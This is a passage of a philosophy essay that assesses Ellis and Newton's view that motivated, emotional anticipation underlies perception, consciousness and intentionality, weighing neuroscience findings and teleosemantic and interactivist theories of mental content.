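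Ellis's definition suggests a better reply, because monitoring is more than having a tendency. A creature could be disposed to restore its water balance without tracking whether it was succeeding. On this reading, (4) is the claim that motivated behaviour normally involves a process, felt or unfelt, that registers how things are going and adjusts what the creature does. This could be false, and Adams's rats look like an exception, but it is probably true of most behaviour that takes any time. It is also true of *E. coli*, which compares the sugar level around it now with the level a few seconds ago, unless Ellis requires more for "a sense of what needs to be done" than a change in how the cell swims.

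This reading weakens the stronger conclusion that (4) was meant to support, that a system without emotion has no intentional states. If emotion is unfelt monitoring, the conclusion rules out intentional states only in systems that don't monitor how well they are maintaining themselves. It doesn't rule them out in systems that monitor themselves without *feeling* anything. Newton's view that people understand the world through motives they feel would need separate support. Ellis can't use "emotion" in the broad sense to make the premise true and then in the narrow sense, which requires feeling, to draw the conclusion.

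In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, DeLancey makes a related complaint about Colombetti's 2014 book *The Feeling Body*, which has the same title as the earlier chapter. He finds it perplexing that enactivists describe bacteria, moulds and sponges in terms he would expect from a psychologist studying people. He also compares her theory with basic emotion theory, according to which a few emotions, such as fear, occur in all cultures because humans inherited them. Colombetti describes an emotional episode as a self-organising pattern of processes across the whole organism, which varies with the context. DeLancey can't think of a test that would distinguish the two theories, and suspects that every basic emotion theorist would agree with her description. He says the enactive theory of vision does better because it predicts that another sense could become somewhat like sight if it interacted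 with the surroundings in similar ways, and researchers are testing this.

DeLancey criticizes Colombetti's account of episodes such as fear, but his complaint applies more strongly to her claim that all cognition is affective. If distinguishing better from worse conditions already counts as affect, nobody could find cognition without affect. The complaint applies less to Ellis, because he commits himself to an order of events. In the interview, he says that emotional areas of the brain become active before the visual cortex has processed what an object looks like. Researchers can test this by measuring the timing in milliseconds.

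## Motivated anticipation in perception: the theory and the evidence

Ellis claims that emotional areas of the brain respond to an object before the visual cortex has determined what it looks like. This claim is part of a larger account of perception that he shares with Newton, in which people look for things before they see them. The account mainly aims to explain why someone consciously sees an object, and it explains less about how any of that person's mental states comes to be about the object.

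### Looking for something and finding it

Suppose a man is waiting at a station for his daughter, who will be wearing a yellow coat. He wants to find her, so he looks for the coat. According to Ellis, looking for something already involves forming an image of it. To form this image, many areas of the man's brain start to do roughly what they would do if he were seeing the coat. If signals from his eyes fit this activity, the two "resonate", and he sees the coat. If nothing fits, he may still be conscious of a yellow coat, but only as something imagined. Ellis compares this to imagining a pink wall as blue, which he thinks is much like looking for blue in the wall and not finding it.

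In their 1998 article, Ellis and Newton said that a person's interest determines which sense the anticipated input will come through, what pattern it will have and what it will mean to them emotionally. The better the anticipation resonates with incoming signals and memories, the more vivid the experience. Ellis cites the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's finding that cats expecting fish produce the brain activity associated with its smell before they can smell any.

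On this account, emotion and motivation are necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Ellis accepts that an animal can learn to expect food without being conscious of expecting it, and that people with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, can respond to things they say they can't see. For consciousness, an interest in the future must produce an image, and in perception that image must resonate with sensory input. Ellis doesn't say how to measure resonance except by asking how vivid the experience is.

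None of this explains intentionality. The man's image is of a yellow coat whether or not his daughter turns up, so a match with incoming signals can't be what makes the image about a coat. The match determines only whether he sees a coat or imagines one. And if an animal can unconsciously expect food, it can have a state about food without meeting the further conditions for consciousness.

The man also sees a pigeon and a dropped glove, which he wasn't looking for. The theory would be false if it said he could see only what he was already looking for. Even if he was ready to notice anything that might matter, that readiness includes no image of a glove, so it doesn't explain why he sees a glove in particular. Ellis answers that the glove first arouses the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. If the glove seems possibly important, emotional areas activate the frontal lobe, which starts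 a search for what it might be, and the parietal lobe supplies possible images. The man sees the glove when one of these images fits the activity in his visual cortex. The image therefore comes before he is conscious of the glove, but after the glove has affected him.

### What expecting a thing does

There is good evidence that expecting something makes it easier to see. Michael Posner, Charles Snyder and Brian Davidson (1980) used a cue to show people where a light would probably appear. People responded faster when the cue was right than when it was wrong. Gary Lupyan and Emily Ward (2013) hid pictures from people by showing each picture to one eye and a flickering pattern to the other. Hearing the word "pumpkin" made people more likely to detect a hidden pumpkin. This is close to what Ellis describes, since the word presumably led them to anticipate a pumpkin's shape, which helped them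 detect a weak signal.

But Posner's participants still saw lights that appeared where they didn't expect them, and Lupyan and Ward's saw some of the pictures after hearing only noise. These experiments show that anticipation can help people see something sooner or more often, but they don't show that people need it in order to see.

People with aphantasia, who say they can't form visual images, offer a more direct test. Joel Pearson and colleagues found in 2008 that imagining one of two patterns made people more likely to see it when the experimenters then showed a different pattern to each eye. When Rebecca Keogh and Pearson (2018) tried this with 15 people with aphantasia, imagining a pattern had almost no effect, though they saw the patterns without difficulty.

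Newton replies to people who report no imagery that imagery needn't be fully conscious, and this idea has gained some support. In 2025 Shuai Chang, Ming Meng and colleagues scanned people with aphantasia while they tried to imagine patterns, and could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex which pattern each person was trying to imagine. In people with ordinary imagery, this activity resembled the activity when they saw the pattern, but the researchers couldn't find that resemblance in people with aphantasia. This is awkward for Ellis, because he defines an image as activity similar to what would happen in perception. He could reply that deliberate imagining differs from the fast, automatic kind that perception needs. That may be right, but it would also weaken the support his theory gets from experiments on deliberate imagery.

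### A third of a second

Ellis's main argument from timing concerns the parietal lobe. Next to it, at the back of the head, is the occipital lobe, where visual processing in the cortex begins. He says that when something new appears, the parietal lobe becomes active about a third of a second after the occipital lobe. Nerve impulses travel at about 100 miles per hour and would have only a few millimetres to go. He concludes that an impulse from the occipital lobe can't be what activates the parietal lobe, and that the stimulus doesn't seem to cause the response. In his view, emotional and frontal areas have activated the parietal lobe instead.

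At 100 miles per hour an impulse would cover about 15 metres in a third of a second, so Ellis is right that travel time can't explain the delay. But a delay doesn't show that the stimulus wasn't the cause. Neurons take time to add up the signals they receive, and activity may pass back and forth between areas many times before it settles. In Ellis's own account, the stimulus starts the process by arousing the thalamus, so it is still a cause of what happens in the parietal lobe, even if its effects reach the parietal lobe by that longer route.

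The remaining claim is that the organism's needs affect the steps in between, and a computational theorist could accept this, as with the thirsty mice.

It is also doubtful that the delay is as Ellis describes it. He cites *Localization of visually evoked cortical activity in humans* (Srebro, 1985), but Srebro located brain activity using electrodes on the scalp, with a resolution of about two centimetres, which is coarse for comparing areas a few millimetres apart. Ellis also cites an article by McHugh and Bahill about people learning to follow a predictable moving target with their eyes without lagging behind it. This is good evidence of anticipation but a strange source for a delay in the parietal lobe.

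Later recordings show visual responses in the parietal lobe much sooner. Regev, Winawer and colleagues (2018), in *Human posterior parietal cortex responds to visual stimuli as early as peristriate occipital cortex*, studied a patient with 112 electrodes on the surface of the right side of the brain in preparation for epilepsy surgery. The primary visual cortex responded first. One patch of parietal cortex responded about 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, at nearly the same time as the visual areas next to the primary visual cortex. The study had only one patient, but earlier studies also found fast responses outside the visual cortex. John Foxe and Gregory Simpson estimated from scalp recordings in 2002 that visual activity reaches even the frontal lobe within about 80 milliseconds. Holle Kirchner and colleagues reported in 2009 that the frontal eye field, which helps control eye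 movements, can respond in 45 to 60 milliseconds.

Ellis could reply that these early responses are unconscious and that his interest is in the later activity that accompanies consciousness. Early parietal activity does seem possible without consciousness. *Early Left Parietal Activity Elicited by Direct Gaze* describes patients who were blind on one side and had learnt to associate a visual stimulus with a threatening sound. When the stimulus appeared on their blind side, activity in the left parietal cortex increased, although they were unaware of the stimulus. But if the parietal lobe has already responded to the stimulus within a tenth of a second, its later activity is not evidence that the signal never arrived from the eyes.

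The later activity sounds like the P3b, a large electrical wave that begins around 300 milliseconds after a stimulus and is strongest over the parietal lobe. Supporters of global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available, long treated the P3b as a sign of consciousness. In 2005 Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Stanislas Dehaene found that it was much larger for words people said they had seen than for words they had missed. But people in such experiments had to report the words, so the wave might have reflected deciding what to say.

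Michael Pitts, Antígona Martínez and Steven Hillyard (2012) separated seeing from reporting. People did a demanding task while short lines in the background sometimes formed a square. When questioned after 240 squares, more than half said they hadn't noticed any. The questions alerted them to the squares, and everyone saw them when they repeated the task. The squares mattered to the task only in a third round. Brain activity distinguished the squares from random lines at 220 to 260 milliseconds whether or not people noticed them. A further difference at 300 to 340 milliseconds appeared only in people who were aware of the squares. The waves that followed, including the P3b, appeared only when the squares were part of the task. Michael Cohen, Pitts and colleagues reported in 2020 that the P3b also disappeared when people saw pictures clearly but did not have to report them.

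These results partly support Ellis's timing. Becoming conscious of a square may take about a third of a second, and the P3b seems to depend on what a person is trying to do. But people consciously saw squares irrelevant to their task without producing a P3b. And the brains of people who noticed nothing still responded differently to squares and random lines. If such a response counts as a state about squares, a visual state can have intentionality before it becomes conscious, or without ever becoming conscious.

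In Ellis's theory, the frontal lobe activates the parietal lobe, but the opposite order can occur. In *Electrical neuroimaging reveals timing of attentional control activity in human brain*, Green and McDonald (2008) gave people a signal to shift their attention. Activity appeared in the parietal cortex 100 to 200 milliseconds before it appeared in the frontal cortex. The parietal cortex then became active again, before the visual cortex began to prepare for the expected stimulus. People with more early parietal activity gained more from shifting their attention. This is good evidence that the brain prepares to see something, which matters more to Ellis's theory than whether the frontal lobe activates first. However, the brain activity in this study was a response to the experimenters' signal.

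### Whether feeling comes before seeing

Ellis relies on Carl Aurell to show that emotional areas respond first. Aurell's articles from the 1980s set out a model of perception and collected evidence for it from brain lesions and event-related potentials, which are small voltage changes that scalp electrodes record after a stimulus. In the interview with Ellis and Maruszewski, Ellis says these recordings are accurate to the millisecond but make it hard to know which brain area the signal comes from. This is a serious problem for his use of Aurell, because structures such as the amygdala lie deep in the brain and contribute little to scalp recordings. Ellis's 2025 article still cites three of Aurell's papers.

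Better evidence has since come from Moshe Bar and colleagues (2006), who showed people pictures so briefly that they recognised only some of them. About 130 milliseconds after a picture appeared, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, differed between pictures people would recognise and pictures they wouldn't. A similar difference appeared about 50 milliseconds later in the temporal lobe, where the brain recognises objects in detail. Bar proposes that a blurred version of the picture quickly reaches the orbitofrontal cortex, which then sends back a guess about what the thing is.

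The orbitofrontal cortex also helps to evaluate things. Lisa Feldman Barrett and Bar therefore proposed in 2009 that the guess includes an "affective prediction", based on how similar things have affected the person's body before. On their view, alarm helps someone to recognise a snake, rather than only following once they have recognised it. This is closer to Ellis's sequence than anything in Aurell. However, Bar's experiment measured recognition, not feeling, and Barrett and Bar's account of what the early activity does is a hypothesis.

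Constantino Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues (2016) recorded directly from the amygdala in patients with epilepsy. The amygdala responded to fearful faces from about 74 milliseconds, well before the visual cortex distinguished fearful faces from others. An emotional area can therefore respond before the slower, more detailed visual processing, but it doesn't seem to respond before the first visual responses, which Regev's patient showed at around 60 milliseconds or earlier.

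The evidence supports a modest version of Ellis's order. A rough look at an object prompts a quick evaluation, which helps settle what the person sees. But the rough look still comes first, and the object causes it. If the object is a snake, some brain state must also carry enough information about it for the evaluation to be alarm rather than delight.

### Failing to see what is in front of one

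Ellis says that inattentional blindness experiments clearly show that people must actively pay attention to be conscious of something. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who introduced the term, described these experiments in a 1998 book. People judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. After a few trials, another shape appeared with the cross without warning. About a quarter of people missed the shape when the cross was where they were looking and the shape was off to one side, but between 60 and 80 per cent missed it when their positions were swapped. In a better-known experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of those counting basketball passes in a film didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

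This is strong evidence against the idea that people are conscious of whatever reaches their eyes. Mack and Rock also found that people seldom missed their own names or a cartoon smiling face. That fits Ellis's theory, because nobody was looking for a name but most people have a standing interest in their own.

It is less clear that the experiments show looking-for is *necessary*. About three-quarters of the people in Mack and Rock's easier condition noticed the shape, though they had no reason to expect it. About half of Simons and Chabris's viewers saw the gorilla. Ellis can say that the people who noticed had a more general interest in whatever turned up, but those who missed the shape or the gorilla presumably had it too. Unless he can measure that interest separately, he can explain either outcome only after it has happened.

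People may also have seen more than they said. Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone, Howard Egeth and Ian Phillips (2025) ran versions of the experiment with about 25,000 people. They asked those who said they had noticed nothing unusual to guess the unexpected object's location, colour or shape. As a group, these people did better than chance. Participants also tended to answer "no" when they were unsure whether they had noticed anything. Some of those who answered "no" may have faintly experienced the object without counting that as noticing, while others may have registered it without experiencing it at all.

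On the first interpretation, people can be conscious of things they aren't attending to, which would remove much of Ellis's evidence. On the second, the experiments don't refute his claim about consciousness, but they provide more examples of unconscious states that carry information about an object. Neither interpretation helps him show that intentionality requires attention. Pae (2025), who writes in the same phenomenological tradition as Ellis, says in *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* that attention affects what stands out in experience but that intentionality doesn't require it.

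Some researchers think people experience far more than they attend to. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand but require different types of explanations* gives the example of someone walking down a busy street, who sees a wide field of colours, shapes, movements and people but can report or act on only a few of them at a time. The article also describes "pure presence", a vividly conscious state with no thoughts, sense of self or perceived objects. If such a state exists, it is hard to say what the person in it is looking for. But the evidence is what people say about it afterwards, and a defender of Ellis could point out that they may have been seeking this state for years.

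### The kitten in the basket

Ellis includes a study of kittens in the reading list that follows the 2024 interview. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark except for about three hours a day, which each pair spent inside a striped cylinder. One kitten walked around in a harness, turning a bar that carried the other in a small basket, so both saw much the same moving stripes. Only the walking kitten controlled the movement, though the other could move its head and, inside the basket, its legs.

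After about 30 hours on average, the walking kittens put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects, and avoided the apparently deep side of a glass-covered drop. The kittens from the baskets did none of these things reliably. The difference was clearest at the drop, where the walking kittens chose the shallow side every time and the others went to either side.

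Enactivists often take this to show that animals must act in order to perceive, but every test required the kittens to do something in response to what they saw. A kitten that steps onto the deep side may not see the drop, or it may see it and not know how to use what it sees to guide its paws. If the second explanation is right, the study is evidence about coordination. The study doesn't show whether the kittens were conscious of the drop under either explanation. The kittens also recovered quickly, responding normally after about two days of moving freely in a lighted room.

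Passengers might also have failed because they were bored or listless. Hein, Held and a colleague addressed this in 1970 by covering one eye of each kitten while it walked and the other eye while it was a passenger. Each kitten could later guide its movements only with the eye that had been open while it walked, so boredom or listlessness can't be the whole explanation.

On the other hand, Richard Walk and colleagues reported in the 1980s that kittens that couldn't walk about learnt to avoid a drop if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars going round a track. Ellis could make more use of this than of the original experiment, because his theory puts motivation ahead of bodily movement, and the result suggests that the passengers were hampered more by having no reason to look than by not walking. It would also make his theory easier to reconcile with the experience of people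 who are paralysed. However, the study was small, and a kitten watching a moving toy car still moves its eyes.

### Damage to the cortex and damage to the brainstem

Ellis thinks studying people with lasting brain damage is more reliable than scanning healthy brains. Drawing on Antonio Damasio's *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), he says that people with damage to the cortex lose particular abilities but can remain conscious, whereas destroying the deeper areas where emotion and motivation begin eliminates consciousness. If so, the parts of the brain that do the most computer-like work matter least to whether a person is conscious.

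The first half of the contrast is familiar to neurologists. People can lose speech, memory or the ability to recognise faces and still plainly be conscious. The second half also has good evidence behind it. In 2003 Josef Parvizi and Damasio described 47 patients with brainstem strokes, 9 of whom were in a coma. Those nine had damage on both sides of the upper half of the tegmentum, which is the rear part of the brainstem. David Fischer and colleagues (2016) narrowed this down to a small region in the upper brainstem. That region was damaged in 10 of 12 patients in a coma but in only 1 of 24 conscious patients. A few cubic millimetres of damage there can cause a coma, even though losing a large piece of cortex often doesn't.

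Ellis goes too far when he says that consciousness remains possible as long as the subcortex is intact. When the heart stops, lack of oxygen can destroy large parts of the cortex while leaving the brainstem working. Some patients with this damage open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but show no sign of being aware of anything. Doctors can be wrong to conclude that a patient is unaware. Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported in 2024 that about a quarter of 241 patients who didn't visibly respond to commands had brain activity suggesting that they were following them. Even so, widespread damage to the cortex seems able to abolish consciousness too.

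Children born with almost no cortex are the best evidence for Ellis's view. Björn Merker, who spent time with several of them and their families, described in 2007 how they smiled, laughed, became upset and preferred familiar people. Many have some remaining cortex, and none can say whether they experience anything, but their behaviour looks like more than reflex.

Even if consciousness depends on the brainstem, this doesn't show that it depends on *emotion*. The damaged region keeps people awake as well as receiving signals about the state of the body, so its loss might abolish consciousness simply because the cortex can't work without its stimulation. Damasio argues that the two functions belong together, because the brain wakes itself partly in order to regulate the body. This is reasonable, but the coma cases can't confirm it, since those patients have lost both functions at once. Also,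 the sleeping woman's belief is about Lisbon even while she sleeps, so being awake isn't what gives a belief its subject matter.

In 2025 Zepeng Fang, Mingsha Zhang and colleagues published evidence that deep brain structures do more than keep people awake. They recorded from the thalamus and frontal lobe of five patients while they tried to detect faint patterns. Activity in certain inner parts of the thalamus differed between seen and unseen patterns earlier and more strongly than in the frontal cortex. This fits well with Ellis's long-held view that conscious seeing requires loops between thalamus and cortex, but it doesn't show that the thalamus had assessed whether the patterns mattered to the patients.

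### Which theory of consciousness the evidence favours

The largest recent test of theories of consciousness did not examine Ellis's. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published results from 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless shapes. The study tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal organisation and locates it mainly towards the back of the cortex. The results matched only some of each theory's predictions. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did, but areas there didn't stay synchronised as integrated information theory predicted. The frontal cortex carried some information about what people were seeing, but lacked the burst of activity workspace theorists had expected when the picture disappeared.

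This leaves room for theories like Ellis's, which give the frontal lobe an early role and don't need it to keep an experience going. But many of the pictures had nothing to do with the participants' task, and the study didn't measure emotion, so it doesn't support the idea that motivation is necessary. Pae argues that proponents of such theories often talk past each other because they are explaining different aspects of consciousness. It seems sensible to treat Ellis's theory this way too, since it explains more about why a person becomes conscious of one thing and not another than about why anyone is conscious at all.

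### Predictions with and without a motive

Ellis and Newton's account resembles predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. Karl Friston, Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy are among its best-known defenders. In both theories, the brain contributes something before the sensory details arrive, and what a person perceives depends on how that contribution and the details fit together.

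A simple version of the correction works like this:

new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (signal − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and *w* is the degree of trust in the signal, from 0 to 1. Suppose a woman expects a suitcase to weigh 20 kilograms, but it feels like 8 when she lifts it. If she trusts what she feels and what she expected equally, *w* is 0.5 and her new estimate is 14 kilograms. If she trusts what she feels much more, *w* might be 0.9 and her new estimate 9.2 kilograms.

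Predictive processing better explains how people notice the unexpected. A surprising signal produces a large error, which makes the brain revise its prediction. In Ellis's account, an anticipation that finds no match produces only an image of something absent. He needs an extra step in which the mismatch prompts the brain to try another image, and he could easily borrow that step from predictive processing.

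The theories also seem to differ on what happens when a prediction is right. Ellis holds that a match increases activity and makes the experience vivid. In the usual version of predictive processing, a correct prediction cancels the signal, so less is left to process. Peter Kok and colleagues found in 2012 that expected patterns produced weaker activity in the primary visual cortex than unexpected ones, but that this activity carried clearer information about the pattern. Both sides can cite part of that result as support, since neither overall activity nor the clarity of the information directly measures how vivid something looks.

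Ellis and Newton's important addition is that anticipation is motivated, so it depends on what matters to the perceiver and not only on what is likely. The man at the station knows that far more grey suits than yellow coats will come through the barrier, but he is looking for a yellow coat. A predictive theorist can say that the man's brain gives extra weight to any signal that might be yellow, by raising *w* for that signal. But something has to determine which signals get the extra weight, and the natural answer is that he wants to find his daughter.

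Friston avoids treating wants as something extra by describing a goal as a kind of prediction that the organism makes true by acting. On that view, the man predicts that he will meet his daughter and moves his eyes and feet until he does. Critics objected that an animal that only wanted to avoid surprises would sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that real animals have built-in expectations of being fed and warm, and so would find starving in a dark room very surprising. This reply works formally, but it makes "expect" mean something close to "need". In the ordinary sense of "expect", the man can badly want to see his daughter while expecting that she has missed her train.

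Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues (2019) separated wanting from expecting. They showed people mixtures of a face and a landscape and asked which was stronger. Participants stood to gain money if the picture was mostly of one kind, but this didn't make that kind more likely. They more often reported seeing the kind they wanted. Part of this was a bias in how they answered, but activity in their visual cortex also shifted towards the kind they were hoping for. Motivation therefore seems to affect perception itself, independently of probability. However, the study shows motivation influencing only how people see ambiguous pictures, which is much less than Ellis claims for it, since people didn't need a bet to see a face.

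In *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston come closer to Ellis than most predictive theorists. They hold that consciousness comes from within the organism and is fundamentally affective, and they connect it with what a physical system must do to stay alive. They suggest that these ideas together give sufficient conditions for feeling, but Ellis, who allows for unconscious purposes and emotions, would ask what else is needed. Their proposal is also about consciousness, and a theory of feeling doesn't by itself explain what makes the suitcase calculation an estimate of *that suitcase*. The calculation can be wrong about a suitcase whether or not anything feels its weight.

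## How an anticipation can be about something, and be wrong

Ellis's motivated anticipation covers both looking for something and expecting it, but of the two, only an expectation can be wrong. The man at the station is looking for his daughter's yellow coat. If she has missed her train, his search fails, but it isn't mistaken, just as it isn't a mistake to check a drawer for keys that may be somewhere else. If he also expects her to be on the train, that expectation is false.

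Both states are intentional, because both are directed at the daughter. But a state that represents the world must be able to misrepresent it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, a state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. Anyone who explains intentionality through anticipation therefore has to say what makes one outcome the anticipated one and any other an error. Ellis says little about this. He holds that a state gets its content from the resistance an action meets. But when a riverbank crumbles under a walker, the crumbling alone doesn't show that she had taken the bank to be firm.

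This problem is about intentionality only. The main solutions to it don't require the creature to be conscious of anything.

### Flies and pellets

A frog flicks out its tongue at a passing fly, and will do the same if someone tosses a small dark pellet past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described cells in the frog's eye that respond strongly to small, dark, moving things. They also noted that a frog surrounded by food will starve if none of it moves.

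A frog that snaps at a pellet seems to mistake it for a fly, but a simple causal theory can't account for the mistake. On this theory, a state represents flies if and only if a fly causes it every time it occurs. Pellets also cause the frog's state, so it can't represent flies. At best it represents something like "a fly or a pellet", in which case the frog was right. Anything else that sets off the snap also becomes part of what the state is about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Counting only the usual cause doesn't help, because a keeper could toss pellets all day and make them the usual cause.

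Ellis's account of perception has a similar difficulty. If a stranger in a yellow coat comes through the barrier, the signals from the father's eyes fit his image as well as they would have if his daughter had come through in hers. He may be wrong to think that she has arrived, but the resonance between image and signal isn't what makes him wrong.

### What the snap is for

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with a relation that leaves no room for error. In his terms, a state R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and, given normal background conditions,

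P(C given R) = 1.

Nothing can indicate what isn't there, but a thing can misrepresent what is there, because it can have the function of indicating something and fail to do it. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank, so a gauge stuck at "full" is wrong when the tank is half empty. A designer gave the gauge its function, but Dretske held that natural selection and learning can give functions to states of animals.

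This is the central idea of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content through biological function. On the usual view, a part's function is whatever past parts of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. A pineal gland therefore has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too damaged to secrete any. Frogs' ancestors survived partly because snapping brought them flies, not pellets, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error, however often it happens.

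Ruth Millikan, whose version is probably the best known, looks at the parts of an animal that use a signal and asks what conditions allowed them to do their job in the past. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive for safety. Diving helped beavers only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Similarly, the frog's stomach could use what the tongue caught only when it was food, so the frog's state is about food and is wrong when the pellet triggers it.

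Karen Neander, who also explained content through selection, disagreed about the pellet. She thought the content of such a state should match what the visual system picks out. Jörg-Peter Ewert had found that toads try to catch a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, like a worm, but usually ignore the same strip when it moves upright. For Neander, a toad that snaps at the lengthwise strip correctly represents something long moving lengthwise, although it gets nothing to eat. It would misrepresent only if something such as brain damage made it respond to the upright strip.

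Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't settle whether a frog is snapping at "food" or at "small dark things". In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were edible, so frogs that snapped at either would have caught the same insects and left the same number of offspring. Many philosophers have tried to answer him, but *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, which proposes its own solution, reports a consensus that none of the earlier answers is convincing. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes philosophers connected with Rutgers University who regarded the whole project as a failure, though its author thinks the theories made important progress.

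Dretske came to think that very simple creatures have no determinate content. His example was marine bacteria whose tiny internal magnets lead them, in the northern hemisphere, north and downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. If someone moves these bacteria to the southern hemisphere, they swim up and die. Their magnets may be misrepresenting where the safe water is, or correctly representing magnetic north, and Dretske saw nothing in the bacteria to decide between these descriptions. He thought that determinate error needs a creature that can learn new signs of the same thing. Toads can do something like this. In 1960 Jane and Lincoln Brower and a colleague reported that toads stung while trying to eat bumblebees then refused both bumblebees and the harmless robber flies that resemble them.

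Teleosemantics counts against line (5), the claim that a system that only reacts has no intentional states. Suppose a keeper feeds a frog through a tube, and the frog does nothing except snap when something small goes past. This frog is purely reactive, because it never looks for anything and, unlike an ordinary frog, doesn't keep itself alive by snapping. On Millikan's theory it still has states about food, because snapping fed its ancestors. Her theory doesn't require the frog itself to have emotion or motivation. Dretske's stricter version requires learning, but an animal can learn to respond to a new cue without ever acting unprompted.

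### Bickhard's argument

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, calls his theory interactivism and looks for the source of error in what the organism is doing now. In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) begins by distinguishing two kinds of stable thing. An atom stays as it is if nothing disturbs it, even in complete isolation, whereas a candle flame needs constant upkeep and goes out in a sealed jar.

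He then defines function by this need for upkeep. Anything that helps keep such a process going serves a function for it, as the flame's heat does for the flame. A bacterium can also switch between swimming and tumbling when conditions change, so it maintains its own ability to maintain itself.

More complex creatures have many possible actions and must choose among them. To do so, they need some indication of which actions are available, since trying an unavailable one wastes effort or does harm. In Bickhard's example, you can't open the fridge for a beer in the middle of a forest. Such an indication can be right or wrong, and Bickhard takes this to be the simplest form of truth and falsity, and so the beginning of representation.

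On Bickhard's account, seeing something small and dark puts the frog in a state that indicates it can flick out its tongue and eat. Flies and pellets both produce this state, but its content depends on how the interaction will go rather than on what produced the state. With a pellet, the interaction doesn't go as indicated, so the state is wrong. This is how Bickhard avoids the original disjunction problem.

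But the problem may return with the outcome the frog anticipates. If the frog anticipates only that something will land on its tongue and go down, a pellet fulfils the anticipation. If it anticipates being fed, a pellet proves the anticipation wrong, though perhaps only much later, when nothing connects the failure to the snap. Bickhard holds that an interaction presupposes the conditions it needs to succeed, so eating presupposes that the thing is edible. He has some basis for saying that the frog anticipates being fed rather than merely swallowing, because only being fed keeps the frog alive. *E. coli*'s attraction to useless chemicals would be an error for the same reason.

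However, staying alive isn't always the right standard. Pacific salmon swim up rivers, spawn and die. A salmon can take the correct turning even though it leads fairly directly to the fish's death. Teleosemantics can easily explain why the turning is correct, since salmon that took it left more offspring. Bickhard would have to say that the fish's anticipation of what lies upstream can be correct whether or not it benefits the fish. That seems true, but it weakens the connection between truth and self-maintenance.

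### A frog without ancestors

Suppose lightning strikes a pond and, by chance, leaves behind a molecule-for-molecule copy of a frog. Donald Davidson told a similar story about a copy of himself, called Swampman. The copied frog snaps at flies exactly as the original does. But it has no ancestors, so on the usual teleosemantic view nothing in it has a function. Until it learns something, none of its states is about flies or anything else, so it can't be wrong when it snaps at a pellet.

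Bickhard thinks this shows that selection history, though it explains how a system came to exist, has no bearing on whether anything in the system serves a function now. The two frogs would do the same things for the same immediate reasons, so if only one of them had contentful states, that would make no difference to either frog. A frog also has no access to its ancestry, so the history that supposedly makes its snap a mistake can't help it notice or correct the mistake.

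Millikan accepted the conclusion about the copy, writing in 1984 that an accidental double of herself would have no ideas, beliefs or intentions. She was not answering Bickhard, but her defence against the general objection applies to his version. She was offering a theory of what beliefs and functions are, not an analysis of how people would describe imaginary cases. Similarly, chemists discovered that water is H2O, and imagining a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O doesn't refute them. She also doesn't claim that a frog's history moves its tongue, but that the history explains why frogs have a mechanism that works this way.

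She also argues from broken parts. A heart that can't pump is defective because pumping is what hearts are for, but it contributes nothing to the body now. If a function is a present contribution, it's hard to see what the heart is failing to do. Bickhard can answer that the rest of the body depends on the heart's pumping. This answer works for hearts, but less well for a damaged kidney when the healthy one has taken over all its work. The body no longer depends on the damaged kidney, yet that kidney is still defective.

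History seems to account well for what a part is supposed to do, but Bickhard also seems right that an organism can't use that history. Elsewhere he emphasises errors that a system can itself detect, because only these can guide learning. The stung toad plainly detected something, since it changed what it did next. A frog that keeps swallowing pellets detects nothing, so if only detectable errors count, its snap isn't an error.

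Bickhard's theory suits Ellis and Newton better than Millikan's does, because motivation in Ellis's sense is something a system has now, and the lightning frog would have as much of it as any other frog. Bickhard's theory also supports a version of line (5). If the tube-fed frog's tongue shoots out when something triggers it, and nothing in the frog indicates what will follow, then its snap involves no content, whatever its ancestors did. But this version depends on anticipation, and emotion plays no part in it unless anticipating is itself a form of emotion.

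### How interactivism differs from enactivism

Bickhard and the original enactivists both began, around 1970, with the idea that living systems know things by their nature. Bickhard thinks enactivists then focused on the wrong feature of life. Their notion of autopoiesis treats a living thing as a unit distinct from its surroundings. He doubts that living things always form such units, and gives the example of a field of crabgrass spreading by runners, some of them alive and some rotting. He thinks the important feature is that a living system actively maintains its relation to conditions outside it. Later enactivists added adaptivity to include this relation, but he considers it an afterthought that fits badly with the rest of their theory.

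Bickhard's more serious complaint about sense-making is that enactivists apply an observer's label when they call an encounter significant *for* an organism, and don't explain how anything could be significant for it. This is a little harsh on Di Paolo, whose account of a bacterium regulating its chances of survival looks much like Bickhard's own. The complaint is more persuasive when applied to truth, because enactivists say a good deal about what is good or bad for an organism but much less about the organism being right or wrong.

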